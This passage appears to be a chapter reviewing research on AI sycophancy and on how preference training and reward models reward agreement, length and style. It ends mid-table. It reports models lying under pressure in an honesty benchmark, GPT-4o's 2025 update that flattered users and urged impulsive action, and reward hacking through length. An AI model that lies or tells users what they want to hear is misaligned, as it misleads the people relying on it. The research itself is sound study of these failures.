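A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. More capable chat models therefore tended to recognize moral norms better and to be more sycophantic. The correlations measure how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. If every step up in capability lowered a safety score by a tenth of a point, the correlation would still be −100%.

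Chat models differ in their later training as well as their pretraining, which could explain the pattern. But Ren and colleagues found much the same among 27 base models, with capability correlations of 70% for TruthfulQA and −66% for sycophancy. This is good evidence that later training is not the only source of the link between capability and sycophancy.

"Safetywashing" suggests that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to improve with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but it warns against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. BBQ, a test of social bias, shows why a test's label is not enough. When a BBQ passage contains the answer to its question, the test mostly measures reading, and the score has a 77% correlation with capability. When the passage leaves the answer open, a biased model can fill the gap with a stereotype, and the correlation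 is −37%.

A wrong answer on TruthfulQA can also be an honest mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate mistakes from lies using 1,500 situations written by people. Each concerns a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example because the truth would be awkward for the organization it is writing for.
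2. Several neutral prompts ask about the same fact. If the answers agree with each other, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.
3. A program compares the answers. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

The rate of lying among ten leading models of the time ranged from 27% of situations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Another language model extracted the answers for comparison, and the final verdicts matched manual labels in 86% of 150 checks.

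Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. Ren and colleagues conclude that scale helps models learn facts but doesn't make them more likely to state those facts under pressure. They attribute differences in honesty to developers' design choices and fine-tuning rather than to pretraining alone.

The negative correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty. A model without a consistent belief cannot lie on this definition, and MASK counts such cases in the model's favour. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50% of the facts, a large one has them about 90%, and each lies about 40% of the facts it has beliefs about. The small model then lies in 20% of situations and the large one in 36%, although they are equally dishonest about what they know. Larger models may also be better at following instructions,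 including instructions to write something misleading. The results still show that models with more knowledge were not more honest.

### Consistent errors

Predictable lying or flattery is a different kind of failure from random slips. In the Qwen3 tests described earlier, Hägele and colleagues found that errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, but errors on the hardest questions did not. They also found that errors became less consistent as reasoning grew longer in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Qwen3. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy.

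Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistent error (variance), so the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. As noted earlier, other researchers have disputed their measure of inconsistency.

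Their forecast also depends on the training objective being right. They split bias into two parts:

bias = (model's deviation from the training objective) + (training objective's deviation from what developers intended)

Greater capability can shrink the first part and the variance, but not the second part. The researchers tested models on multiple-choice and coding tasks with clear correct answers, so the second part was probably close to zero. They warn that if the objective is wrong, the second part would make up most of the remaining error as models improve. Feedback biased towards agreement would be an example of a wrong objective.

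Majority voting can make an error more common if the model already makes it in most attempts. If a model gives a wrong answer in 20% of attempts, taking the majority of five independent attempts lowers the error rate to about 6%. But if sycophancy leads it to side with a mistaken user in 80% of attempts, the majority is wrong about 94% of the time.

### The dispute over sycophancy and size

Ever since researchers began measuring sycophancy, they have disagreed about whether larger models are more sycophantic. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that they are. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) found the same in Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. Also in 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist disputed the claim on the forum LessWrong, reporting that OpenAI's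 base models were not sycophantic at any size.

Canale's test used the questions from Perez and colleagues, so the rise from 61% to 96% repeats their finding in a newer family of base models. The negative correlation among the 27 base models in *Safetywashing* supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows that nostalgebraist was wrong about OpenAI's models, which had different pretraining data. More recent web text contains many conversations with chatbots, and a base model could learn from them to continue a dialogue agreeably. That would explain the disagreement, but none of these studies tested it. The evidence suggests that sycophancy rises with size in several model families, but doesn't establish that it does in all of them.

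Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no trend toward more sycophancy in newer models, which suggests that greater capability does not always bring more sycophancy. They sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of it to give to a stranger, and in each message the user leaned one way or the other. They measured sycophancy as the share of the considerations in the reply that supported the user's leaning.

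All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing considerations. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting considerations has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.766). The newest models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, came out in 2026. Higher reasoning effort made little difference in the three models where Conlon and Schwardmann varied it.

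The comparison used release dates, not model sizes. The trend could also be flat because scale increased sycophancy while developers trained against it. The measure may miss some change too, because about 27% of replies contained no considerations on either side and were counted as balanced. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that rising capability makes products steadily more sycophantic regardless of what developers do.

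A sycophantic reply does not always mislead the reader. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without a chatbot's advice. The advice favoured each person's initial leaning, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the advice than without it. The replies still contained useful facts and some opposing arguments. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, nearly all of this convergence disappeared.

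### Knowledge as an explanation

Most of the studies that found a rise asked for opinions, whereas a larger model might resist a user who is wrong about a fact because it knows more. A simple formula shows how both trends could occur together. Suppose that a model's knowledge favours the correct answer by an amount k, and the user's statement favours a wrong answer by an amount u. Using the same curve as for reward scores,

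P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k − u)))

With the user's influence, u, fixed at 2, the probability of a correct answer rises from 27% when the model's knowledge, k, is 1 to 73% when k is 3 and 95% when k is 5. On a question of opinion there is no fact to know, so k is zero and the model agrees with the user 88% of the time at any size. If larger models also make more use of what the user has said, u grows too, and the models agree with users' opinions more often. Their accuracy on factual questions then depends on whether k or u grows faster.

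The best evidence for this account comes from questions about trivia and school science. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on 42,600 questions with answers of a word or a short phrase. They asked each question with no suggestion from the user, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and worded the suggestions in 21 ways. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after an incorrect suggestion. It fell as models grew, mostly between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and changed little above that.

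As the knowledge account predicts, models abandoned correct answers more often when the questions were harder. Seo and colleagues graded each question by how many of three reference models could answer it. In geography, models abandoned 43% of their correct answers to the hardest questions and 11% of those to the easiest. A larger model also answers more hard questions correctly, so more of its correct answers are easy to overturn with an incorrect suggestion. That should have raised its sycophancy rate, which makes the observed fall more convincing.

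When a model's first answer was wrong and the user offered an incorrect suggestion, the model switched to the right answer in only about 10% of cases on average, with no consistent trend by size. This is consistent with the model having already failed to answer correctly without any pressure. When the suggestion was correct, models fixed about 53% of their wrong answers, and in most families the larger models benefited more.

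But some wordings still had a large effect. Suggestions phrased as a shared view, such as "We think the answer is X", lowered accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the rate without a suggestion. Seo and colleagues note that this wording may have changed the task, since it also attributes the opinion to the model. Claims of expertise made little difference.

Claims of expertise strongly affected how models answered medical questions. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions with four options and then suggested each wrong option in turn, either plainly or after the words "I am a medical expert". The table covers some of these models, and its last two columns give the share of wrong suggestions that a model adopted on questions it had first answered correctly. To allow for random switching, Christophe and colleagues subtracted an estimate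 based on how often the model moved to a wrong option that nobody had suggested.

| Model | Accuracy with no suggestion | Adopted plain suggestions | Adopted an "expert's" suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72% | 30% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78% | 24% | 49% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 10% | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92% | 9% | 38% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 21% | 22% |
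| Llama 3 70B | 84% | 22% | 29% |

Qwen3 fits the knowledge account when the suggestion is plain, but Llama 3 does not. Llama 3's sycophancy rate was 57% at 1 billion parameters. From 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the models learned much more medicine yet became slightly easier to mislead. A change in the mix of questions the models knew could explain this increase without any loss of resistance. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model would average the observed 22% if it still adopted 14% of wrong suggestions on the questions the 3-billion-parameter model knew, and 38% on those only the larger model knew. But the same argument applies to Qwen3, whose rate fell, so something else must explain the difference between the two families.

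Claimed expertise is harder for the account to explain. The largest Qwen3 model answered 92% of questions correctly by itself but only 67% when a supposed expert suggested wrong answers. In the formula, the claim raised u enough to cancel much of what the model knew. Deferring to a doctor is sometimes reasonable, which may be why the claim mattered more here than in trivia. But its effect also depended on where it appeared. Moving it from the user's message to the developer's general instructions lowered DeepSeek V3.1's rate from 27% to 10%. The doctor's supposed knowledge was the same in both places, so the larger effect was not simply a sensible response to expertise.

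Images may be another exception. Canale cites a 2026 study by Hong and Quan of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that read text and images. As the models grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, reliance on shortcuts in the wording of a question fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while a measure of sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. A picture, unlike a political opinion, can show that the user is wrong, so this suggests that a larger model may have the relevant information and still agree with the user.

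Knowledge therefore explains part of the difference between factual and opinion questions, but a larger model must also give that knowledge more weight than the user's claim. Pretraining mainly supplies the knowledge. Seo and Christophe and their colleagues tested models that had further training after pretraining. Training on human preferences can add sycophancy when people reward agreeable answers, so differences in this later training may explain why size helped Qwen3 more than Llama 3.

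## How preference training produces sycophancy

Later training can make a model more sycophantic without changing its size. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in the chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

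OpenAI updates GPT-4o by repeating the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. But neither mentions a larger model or more pretraining, and returning to the previous version of the same model restored more balanced answers.

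Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied largely on whether people liked the answers.

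By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

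### What annotators reward

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in data that developers had already used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a weighted sum of the features as the difference between the two scores:

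score of A − score of B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight in people's choices. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature of an answer changed its probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. When a user is wrong, these two preferences favor different answers.

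Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then scored different replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A convincing reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's message and could not use the internet, so some of their errors probably came from being unable to check the facts rather than from a preference for flattery.

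A reward model with these weaknesses can still reduce sycophancy, but less than a better one would. The researchers sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then kept the highest-scoring reply. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that Claude 2's reward model selected were sycophantic. An ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would have selected sycophantic replies about 25% of the time.

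The effects of actual training were mixed too. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. It also became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning contribute to sycophancy.

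### From reward to behaviour

Whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy depends on how the reward relates to the answers a model already gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the relationship. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before the training. If training maximizes the reward r with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

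p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(b × r(y)) / Z

The number b measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

Let q be the share of answers that agree with the user before training. Write m₁ for the average of exp(b × r) among the agreeing answers and m₀ for its average among the others. The share that agrees after training is then exactly

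q × m₁ / (q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀)

When b is small, exp(b × r) is close to 1 + b × r. Write r₁ and r₀ for the mean rewards of the two groups, and r̄ for the mean over all answers. Substituting the approximation and dropping terms in b² leaves

change in the rate of agreement ≈ b × (q × r₁ − q × r̄)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of agreement and reward, a measure of how far the two rise together. Since r̄ = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀, it simplifies:

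change in the rate of agreement ≈ b × q × (1 − q) × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose the model agrees with the user 40% of the time, agreeing answers earn 0.5 more reward on average, and b is 2. The estimated change is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, which raises the rate of agreement to 64%. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all others have another, the exact formula gives 0.4e/(0.4e + 0.6), or 64.4%. If agreeing answers instead earn 0.5 less, the same training procedure makes the model less sycophantic, with an estimated agreement rate of 16% and an exact rate of 19.7%.

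The formula also shows how OpenAI could have caused the problem by reweighting its rewards. Suppose the main signal scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, and user ratings score it 0.5 higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the combined gap is −0.14, and training with the values of q and b above lowers the rate of agreement from 40% to about 33%. With equal weights, the gap is +0.10 and the rate rises to about 45%, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights.

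Pretraining affects the result through q. If a model knows a fact well enough to agree with the user's mistake only 1% of the time, q × (1 − q) is about 0.01, and the training in the example raises the rate only to 2.7%. Knowledge gained from scale can therefore limit the damage from a biased reward, but only while b stays moderate. With b at 10, the same reward gap would raise the rate from 1% to 60%. Larger base models also agree more often with users' opinions, so they start with a higher q on such questions.

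Strong training can also reverse the effect. Suppose that every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10% are excellent and earn 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, so weak training with b at 0.5 raises its rate from 40% to 45%. With b at 2, most answers are excellent corrections, and agreement drops to 11%. The effect also depends on the answers the starting model tends to give, so the same reward model can have opposite effects on two models. That could be why Claude 2's reward model increased one kind of sycophancy in training and reduced it when selecting another model's replies.

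The reward gap itself comes from the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices correctly, the gap equals the average, over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, of

ln [P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

The gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, so the average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

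Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour agreement because they like a supportive tone or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

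### Penalizing agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

penalty = ln(m₁/m₀) / b, or zero if this is negative

In the example with two reward levels, the penalty of 0.5 exactly cancels the gap, so the rate of agreement stays at 40%. The researchers prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The aim is to preserve as much as possible of everything else that people's preferences teach.

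The paper reports no training run with the correction. It cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy in the highest-scoring answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model in training can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction only prevents preference training from increasing sycophancy, so a model that agreed with 96% of false claims beforehand would still do so afterwards.

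The researchers tested this mechanism experimentally. For each prompt containing a user's hint or challenge, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model generate several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. The agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so part of the gap in scores may reflect tone or other cues that reward models learn.

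### When agreement is appropriate

A preference for agreeable answers is harmless if the user is usually right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated valid user claims from invalid ones in three public datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit agreement. It matched human experts about 92% of the time when judging whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

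The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other one. The last two columns give the difference between these rates for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
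| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that annotators generally reward flattery. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing is right, and Community Alignment shows hardly any preference for agreement. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreeing with invalid claims is large. Appropriate agreement can also lead to sycophancy, because a reward model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn from the valid ones to reward agreement with both. The researchers make this point themselves, but they did not train models on the three datasets to measure how much sycophancy each would produce.

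They recommend drawing annotators from a wider population and rebalancing the data by the validity of users' claims. The differences between the three datasets suggest that the choice of annotators and their instructions could matter, although the datasets also contain different conversations.

### Preference pairs that look neutral

Rebalancing depends on the source of the problem being visible in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case in which the source was not visible. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected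 one.

The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo switched in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers left the rate at 33%.

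The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. Training on these pairs alone produced even more sycophancy than training on the full dataset. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were the chosen ones, cut the sycophancy rate to 0.6%. The swap is not a practical fix, because it also reduced accuracy on the full set of exam questions from 56% to 39%.

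Almost none of the preference pairs resembled the test. Only 4% were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. A language model used as a judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stated view. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. If the labels had any direct effect on agreement with mistaken users, they should have discouraged it.

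What predicted the result was which models had written the answers. Qwen3 32B gave in to the challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln [P(chosen model writes y) / P(rejected model writes y)]

Training on such pairs makes a student more like one writer and less like the other, perhaps even in ways the pairs never show. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Because DPO exaggerates differences, a student can become more sycophantic than either writer. Ordinary fine-tuning on just the chosen answers raised OLMo's rate to only 21%, while six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers did at least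 as much harm as DPO.

This is consistent with the covariance formula, which applies to whatever reward the model is trained on, but it shows that researchers cannot always infer that reward by counting agreeable answers in the preference data. Preference training can therefore produce sycophancy even when the labels are not biased in the ordinary sense.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the user objects. When the challenge named a specific wrong answer, OLMo already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gave in to the vaguer challenges, accepted 59% of the named answers, slightly more than Qwen3 32B. It may have held firm against the vaguer challenges mostly because it tends to repeat itself. The study is clear evidence that preference pairs can transmit a tendency to abandon answers under vague pressure, but weaker evidence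 about sycophancy in general. It also tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Filtering pairs and adding more

The change in OLMo does not seem to come from a few bad examples. Blank and colleagues tried to find the pairs responsible by comparing the model's internal activity before and after DPO, then looking for pairs that push in the direction of that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. A second method selected the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage giving in, but training on them produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than training on random pairs.

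Adding pairs of the same kind made the problem worse. The table shows how often the model gave in after training on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen3 models.

| Number of pairs | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

With 75,000 pairs, the rate was about as high as after training on the full dataset. The researchers infer that a developer could remove over 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy. That holds if the remaining pairs all come from the two Qwen3 models. A random 30% of the full dataset might produce less sycophancy, because it would include many pairs from other sources, which had a weaker effect.

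Changing which models write the answers worked much better than filtering. The original Tülu 3 8B model learned from pairs written by a varied pool of models and selected by a GPT model. Its rate of giving in fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When the researchers kept Tülu's prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the answers, DPO raised the rate to 27%. Blank and colleagues recommend using answer-writing models with similar levels of sycophancy. More capable models often write better answers and are often more sycophantic, so a developer who always takes the chosen answers from the largest available model may pass its sycophancy on to a smaller one.

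As in the earlier calculation with biased labels, more human labels do not remove an error that annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction. They present no experiment, but even a weak shared influence would matter. If any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labels carry as much information as

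n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, even a million labels are worth no more than 100 independent ones, and the measured preference would typically be off by about 5 points. Labels collected under different conditions might reduce that error.

### AI judges and user profiles

Developers could avoid annotators' biases by having a language model judge the answers, but the judge's instructions can introduce the same preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

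For each of 20 such values, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for the copies rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The difference between the first two groups grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points at the end, and it had the same sign for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

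Sycophancy can also increase after training ends. Many chatbots now receive a profile of the user or excerpts from earlier conversations along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages with and without this context. A one-paragraph profile that matched the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and programming slightly reduced agreement, so the added length was not responsible.

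The profiles were synthetic and stated preferences more plainly than most real users do, which probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the result fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. The models' parameters were the same with and without the profile, so a developer can reduce this part of the problem without retraining, for instance by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a factual correction.

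## Reward models that score length and style

Agreement with the user, length, formatting and confident wording can all raise an answer's score without making it better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied length on three datasets and concluded that RLHF "to a surprising extent, relies on optimizing response length". Its results cast doubt on improvements that other researchers had credited to reinforcement learning. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the same work also found that the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

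### How length earns a reward

Annotators may choose the longer of two equally good answers, in which case the labels are biased feedback. Or they may judge quality correctly, but the better answers tend to be longer because they explain more. In that case the labels are correct, and length is spuriously correlated with quality.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how preference training picks up spurious cues. They give annotators who favour longer answers as an example, but their proofs assume that length alone never changes an annotator's choice, so the proofs concern cues that are merely correlated with quality.

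Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the better one, which is also the longer one in 70 pairs. A reward model that uses only length is right 70% of the time, but it scores padding as highly as a fuller explanation of the same length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it scores the longer answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A chatbot that writes long answers half the time then trains on these scores. In the RLHF formula given earlier, with b = 5, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by (70/30)⁵, or about 69, so nearly 99% of the chatbot's answers become long.

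Real reward models also detect quality, though imperfectly. Suppose that the model has a second feature, a reading of quality that points to the better answer in 60% of pairs, independently of length. The best-fitting score of answer A minus that of answer B is then

±ln(0.60/0.40) ± ln(0.70/0.30) = ±0.41 ± 0.85

with a plus sign for each feature that favours A. When the two features disagree, length outweighs quality and the longer answer gets the higher score. A quality reading that was right 80% of the time would be worth 1.39 and would outweigh length, but a long answer would still earn an extra 0.85.

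Moya and colleagues derive a more general result for training that changes the model only slightly. With one quality feature and one cue, the weight on the cue is proportional to

v × m_s − k × m_q

Here m_s and m_q are the average differences between the two answers, chosen minus rejected, in the cue and in the quality feature. v is the average squared difference in the quality feature, and k is the average product of the two differences. In the example, with each difference counted as +1 or −1, m_s = 0.4, m_q = 0.2, v = 1 and k = 0.08, so the expression equals 0.384. If the quality feature were always right, m_q would be 1, k would be 0.4 and the expression would be zero. Correct labels therefore don't always lead a model to reward length, but they usually do when the model measures quality imperfectly.

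All four quantities are averages over the kind of data used for training, so, as with biased labels, more pairs of the same kind do not remove the weight on the cue. The researchers confirmed this with a small neural network in *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, their post on the forum LessWrong. As the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% on pairs that reversed the usual correlation between the cues and quality.

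### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. Developers label the winner of each tie at random, or include the pair twice with opposite labels. The training method stays the same.

If we add 300 ties between a long and a short answer to the 100 pairs, the longer answer wins 150 of the ties and 220 of all 400 comparisons. In the model that uses only length, the longer answer's lead then falls from 0.85 to ln(220/180), about 0.20.

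Ties have this effect because the training loss penalizes confident mistakes more than it rewards correct guesses. With a lead of 0.85, the model gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning. A label in favour of the longer answer pushes the lead up in proportion to 0.3, and a label against it pushes the lead down in proportion to 0.7. When the two labels are equally common, these labels on their own would shrink the lead to zero. The ordinary pairs push it up, so it settles above zero.

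The answers in a tie don't differ in quality, so ties don't directly affect the weight for quality. Refitting the model with the 60% quality reading gives a weight of 0.39 for quality, almost the same as before, and 0.19 for length. The model now gives a higher score to the answer with the better quality reading, even when the other answer is longer.

A reward model that stops using length loses some accuracy wherever the old correlation between length and quality still holds. On new pairs like the original 100, the longer answer is better 70% of the time and the quality reading is right only 60% of the time, so accuracy falls by 10 points. On pairs where the longer answer is better only 30% of the time, accuracy rises from 30% to 60%.

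The amount of shrinkage depends on how many ties there are and how much their answers differ. Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues prove that the share of the original weight that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and λ and τ are the average squared differences in the cue among ordinary pairs and ties. In the example, α is 0.25 and the differences are equally large, so the limit is 25%. This is close to the fall from 0.85 to 0.20.

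In the neural network experiment, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy on the reversed pairs from about 25% to about 70%. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, were almost perfectly correlated with value in the training data. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

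| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
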